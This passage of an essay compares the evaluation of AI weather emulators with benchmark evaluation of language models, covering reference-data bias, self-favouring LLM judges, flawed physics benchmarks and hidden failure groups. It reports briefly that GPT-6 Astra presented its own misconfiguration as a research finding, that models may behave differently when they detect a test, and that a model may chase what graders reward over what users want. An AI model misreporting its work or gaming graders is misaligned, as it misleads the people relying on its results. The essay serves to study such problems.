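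They found a similar bias in ACE2, a learned emulator that simulates the climate over decades. ACE2 takes the carbon dioxide level as an input. For 1996–2010, a period left out of its training data, its winter land temperatures averaged 0.35 K too low and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. The bias was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most.

Landsberg and Barnes suggest that ACE2's cold bias arises because its predictions drift towards the average of its training data, which centre on about 1975. The bias is not a failure to extrapolate to unprecedented warmth, because the training data included most years from 2011 to 2022, when the climate was warmer than in the test. Adding carbon dioxide as an input did not prevent the bias.

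Rackow and colleagues, whose study Landsberg and Barnes summarize, tested larger changes in climate by running Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS on weather from 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The models were generally too warm in 1955, slightly too cold in 2023 and much too cold in 2049, though the 2049 forecasts could only be compared with another model's simulation. Sun and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that short forecasts remain fairly skilful in a different climate. A forecast can predict the movement of weather systems well and still be too cold.

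Emulators face a harder problem with rare events. One reason to build them is that they can simulate thousands of years with little computation, and those years should contain many more extremes than the 40 or so years of training data. But if an emulator cannot produce storms stronger than those it learned from, the extra years provide no reliable information about stronger storms. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and say it still needs testing. They suggest adding extremes from physics-based simulations to the training data, and KIT lists the same remedy.

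### Record weather in data-sparse regions

Unprecedented weather often occurs where observations are sparse. *Beyond the record* cites findings that unprecedented heat is emerging fastest in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from year to year. Many tropical countries also have few weather stations, so a bad forecast of record heat there could come from the new conditions, a poor starting state or an error in the reference data.

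Even the list of heat records is uncertain because it depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two datasets also placed extreme heat in different parts of Africa. A record is especially sensitive to errors because it is the highest of many values, so one false warm reading can set a threshold that real heat does not reach for years.

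Their regional results show that forecasts for Africa are hard to interpret. The learned ensembles' gains on record heat were among the smallest there. WeatherNext 2 was worse than the IFS on temperatures overall in western Central Africa, yet some of the largest gains for extreme heat were over Central Africa, where the IFS had done badly in a year with many extremes. These maps use ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and few stations are available to confirm them.

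One way to separate the causes would be to group stations by how many others are nearby, then score forecasts of ordinary and extreme heat separately in each group. The forecast errors below are invented to show what to look for.

| | Ordinary heat | Extreme heat |
|---|---|---|
| Many stations nearby | 1.5 K | 2.5 K |
| Few stations nearby | 2.0 K | 4.0 K |

Extreme heat adds 1.0 K to the error where stations are dense and 2.0 K where they are sparse, so sparse observations seem to make the problem with new weather worse. Researchers would again need a physics-based forecast at the same stations as a control. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, they would have to choose the extreme cases without using the outcome, for example by taking days when either model predicted extreme heat. A first test could use the 5,778 stations, but it would be weakest in the regions with the fewest stations.

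Antarctica is largely missing from this evidence. Zhang and colleagues, Biegert and colleagues, *Beyond the record*, and Landsberg and Barnes all left it out. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) covers only land between 60° S and 80° N.

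## Lessons for evaluating other capable models

Several problems in scoring learned weather models also affect language models and medical image classifiers. Language models that grade answers rank their own answers too favourably. Physicists who examined 308 apparent failures on physics benchmarks blamed the model for only 19. Models with equal benchmark scores can perform very differently in use.

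Forecasters' methods for dealing with weak reference data can help in other fields, but forecasters have advantages that evaluators of language models often lack. They can measure the weather that follows a forecast and compare learned models with physics-based ones, and neither the weather nor the forecasting model reacts to being tested.

### Graders that share the model's errors

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. If the two models are related, the judge may accept the other's mistakes, much as checking a forecasting network against ERA5 can miss errors the network learned from ERA5.

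A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because the judge may prefer an answer of its own that really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. If a judge ranks its answer first and the others rank it third on average, the bias is two places, however good the answer is.

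Every judge in the study ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The bias remained after adjusting for answer order and for how generously each judge scored, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase. Hiding names therefore does little to reduce the bias, probably because the judge responds to something in the text itself.

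Replacing the judge with a related model may not help. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines whether judges that never grade their own answers are biased towards models of the same family. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Switching from ERA5 to ECMWF's operational analysis has a similar weakness, since both rely on the IFS.

Averaging over many judges removes only the errors they do not share. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average over $n$ judges is

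$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If each judge's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma=1$ and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, the average of ten judges has a typical error of 0.74. Adding more judges can't reduce this below 0.71, whereas ten judges with independent errors would have a typical error of 0.32. ERA5's ten-member ensemble has the same limitation, because averaging its members doesn't remove the errors they share.

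*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a bias of this kind. Judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. The judges' ratings of wordiness also correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Checking whether the judges agreed with each other would not have revealed either difference.

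### Models that expose errors in the reference

A model's disagreement with the reference can also reveal that the reference is wrong, as GraphCast's did when Christensen and colleagues traced a false warm signal over Ethiopia. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases in theoretical physics. Its 50 unpublished research problems came from experts, and each had an answer that a computer could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, solved 49 of them.

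Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in each case.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found such faults on a larger scale. Physicists checked questions from six benchmarks and looked for the source of each apparent error by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

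| Benchmark | Flawed question or reference solution | Correct answer marked wrong | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

In one PHYBench question, a model answered that the tension in a rope was $P/(3\sqrt6)$. The automatic grader gave it no credit, although the answer equals the reference solution, $\sqrt6P/18$. Scoring a mountainside forecast against a thermometer in the valley produces a similar error, because the forecast and the reading can both be right.

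For all the benchmarks except CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the physicists checked only questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. Such an audit cannot find wrong answers that match a wrong reference answer. These matches should be rare if experts write the solutions independently, because the model would have to make the same mistake as the expert. But some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a mistake the model shares with those tools could go unnoticed.

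Looking for flawed questions only among those a model got wrong also inflates its corrected score, because flawed questions that were marked correct stay in the test. Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions as flawed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79%. If the model had earned no credit on those 86, dropping them would have raised its score to 82% without any change in the marking. They acknowledge that the scores before and after correction cover different questions.

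CMT-Benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because the physicists checked all 50 questions, repaired 29 and excluded only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61% to 87%, which is good evidence that the original benchmark understated its ability.

### Weak groups hidden by averages

An average score can hide a model's failure on a group that has no label of its own. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this hidden stratification and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups. For example, images labelled "tumour" might include an easily recognized common type and a rare, dangerous type that is harder to recognize. If the rare type made up 5% of tumours and the classifier missed all of them, it could still detect 95% of tumours.

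Splitting the score by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, may not reveal the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures can depend on technical features of the images, such as artefacts specific to one hospital, and often do not match the labels developers have. Income is a similarly imperfect label for data-sparse regions.

Researchers can also search for groups automatically by clustering images that a network represents in similar ways. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so the representation may have lost the feature that explains the failures. Methods that flag unusual images can also miss small changes in how an image was taken, even when those changes make the classifier less accurate.

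Languages with little written material online are perhaps the closest parallel to data-sparse regions. A language model has less text to learn from in these languages, and evaluators often test it with questions machine-translated from English. Translation systems also tend to be weaker in these languages, so both the model and the test are likely to be poor. Bad translations could lower the model's score, but translated questions could also inflate it, because they can use phrasing that resembles the model's training text and omit local knowledge that speakers need.

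### Equal scores and different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports examples of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

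A small example shows how it arises. Suppose a model estimates temperature from two sensors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always agree with each other and with the true temperature in the training data. Every model of the form

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

then fits perfectly, whatever the value of $w$. If the second sensor later reads 2 °C too high, the error is $2(1-w)$, which is zero for $w=1$ and 2 °C for $w=0$. The test score gives no reason to prefer one value, so an arbitrary choice, such as the random starting values for training, can decide which model results.

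D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by retraining models with such arbitrary changes and then stress-testing them. The retrained models scored similarly on ordinary tests but differed on the stress tests. If the models had all failed in the same way, a mismatch between the training data and real use would have been a better explanation. One skin cancer classifier they cite relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helped it predict cancer in the test images, but would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient.

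The research organisation Epoch AI compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own work. Its staff graded the models by hand on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard expected of an Epoch employee. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had similar scores on Epoch's benchmark index.

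*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test in which the models' predecessors each met 65% of the rubric items, which does not mean they completed 65% of the tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

The 17-point gap depends on a small set of tasks. The earlier round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If all 11 counted equally, a 47-point difference on four of them would produce that gap. The gap shows that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to performance on a particular kind of work, but it isn't evidence of underspecification in the strict sense, because two companies trained the models in different ways.

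Testing models on different tasks can reverse their ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judged it weak at software engineering. An overall index can also hide such differences. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

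### Checks that need no reference data

Where no reliable reference exists, evaluators can still look for outputs that cannot be right. Ben-Bouallègue (2026), in *What is a realistic forecast?*, calls this falsification and distinguishes it from two more familiar kinds of check:

$$V=v(x_i,y_i),\qquad D=d(X,Y),\qquad F=f(x_i,K).$$

Verification measures the distance between a forecast and the observation for the same occasion. A diagnostic compares the general characteristics of forecasts and observations, such as their averages or how much they vary. Falsification tests a forecast against established physical knowledge, so it needs no observation. For example, a forecast of negative rainfall fails the test anywhere on Earth. The checks on pressure heights and cyclone winds described earlier work the same way.

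Ben-Bouallègue takes the term "falsification" from the philosopher Karl Popper but applies it to refuting a forecast with established theory, rather than a theory with an observation. Falsification can also catch what Ben-Bouallègue calls hallucinations, features that look statistically plausible but an expert would recognize as mistakes. Ordinary scores usually miss these, so people need to examine individual forecasts.

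As with those earlier checks, a forecast can pass this test and still be wrong. Developers can also design a network that never produces negative rain, or set negative values to zero afterwards. The model will then always pass, even if its rainfall forecasts are no better. Ben-Bouallègue adds that researchers still disagree about whether they can measure physical realism with a number.

A similar check is possible for language models. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive tests, which change an input and check whether the output changes as it should. If a model gives incompatible answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer is wrong. If this happens for 20% of questions, the model's average error rate over the two wordings must be at least 10%. The test misses mistakes that the model repeats in both wordings, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

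### An evaluation procedure

An evaluation should start by stating what the model must get right, for whom and under what conditions. *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* (Wahl, 2026) explains that scoring a weather model against an analysis measures how well it reproduces the reanalysis it learned from. A forecaster who cares about the rain on a farm needs a different test. Similarly, suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer patients' questions in a language with little online text. The advice must be correct and patients must understand it, so another language model's approval is not enough.

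The next step is to find reference data that the model and related models did not help to produce. For the hospital, doctors who speak the language could write down real patients' questions and answer them without AI tools. Using several sources is safer than relying on one, provided their errors are independent.

Evaluators then need to measure the reference's own error. They can ask experts to re-mark a random sample, including answers that the original grader accepted. Let $\alpha$ be the share of correct answers the grader rejects and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy is

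$$p_{\text{measured}}=p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\beta,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
p=\frac{p_{\text{measured}}-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

Suppose a model scores 60% and the grader rejects 10% of correct answers. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, the model's true accuracy is 66%. If the grader is a related model that makes the same mistakes, and so accepts 30% of wrong answers, the true accuracy is only 50%. Evaluators should therefore estimate $\beta$, the rate at which the grader accepts wrong answers, separately for each model they compare, since a grader may share more errors with one model than with another.

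Evaluators should also split scores by group and normalize them against guessing, for the same reason that forecasters use skill scores. A model that gets 70% on four-option questions has covered 60% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, because $(0.70-0.25)/(1-0.25)=0.60$. With two options, the same 70% covers only 40%. The hospital could split scores by dialect and medical specialty, then search the errors for groups that its records do not identify.

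To test whether a model works in unfamiliar conditions, evaluators need to withhold whole groups of related examples, as spatial cross-validation does with regions, because a new test question can still closely resemble one in the training data. Many contributors to *TheoPhysEval* changed details of a problem they had solved in a recent paper, so the answer was new but the method was already known. This is a fair test for a physicist who wants to adapt known methods, which is what Chandra and colleagues set out to measure, but it gives less information about problems that need a new method.

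Chandra and colleagues also tested Astra without web search. It solved 46 problems instead of 49, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature. Removing web search resembles removing some of the observations used to start a forecast, because neither changes the trained model. Withholding a subject or language from training would test generalization more directly, but usually only the developer can do it. For weather models, WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* describes plans to avoid overlap between training and test data and to improve verification in Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions.

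Evaluators should report what they could not check. Ansari and colleagues had experts for only 56 of the 70 CritPt questions and kept 54 after repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on those 54. If the 14 unchecked questions are sound, its score on all 68 could range from 69% (all 14 wrong) to 90% (all 14 right). Evaluators of weather models could likewise leave areas without independent measurements blank on a map, instead of colouring them with scores against ERA5.

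### Limits of the comparison

A weather forecast has a definite outcome, such as whether rain falls on a town tomorrow, which a gauge can record without any forecasting model. Many answers from language models have no comparable outcome. Experts may disagree for years about whether a proposed research project was worthwhile, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers had chosen another. Graders then have to rely on judgement, as Epoch's staff did.

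However, evaluators of language models can often return to an old question, whereas nobody can go back and measure the rain from a storm that passed over a part of the Congo Basin with no gauge. The physicists who audited the six benchmarks could derive missing solutions and correct faulty ones, but a new rain gauge would only help check future forecasts.

Forecasters can also use physics-based models as a control, but no equivalent covers the wide range of tasks that language models perform. People can serve as a baseline, but they vary in skill and take time to test, and those who use AI tools are no longer independent. Falsification is also harder outside physics and mathematics, because no accepted set of laws can rule out most bad advice in the way that a computer can reject an invalid proof.

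Measuring the atmosphere does not change its behaviour, and GraphCast's forecast depends only on the weather data it receives. A language model's prompt may reveal that it is being tested, so the model may behave differently in a test than in use. It may also tailor its output to what the grader is likely to reward. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives one commentator's impression, rather than a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, even when this differs from what the user wants.

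Developers of weather models and language models can train towards a known score. Training a weather model to minimize squared error produces blurred forecasts, and Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train language models for particular benchmarks. Keeping a test secret reduces this problem, but a language model may still recognize that a question looks like a test.
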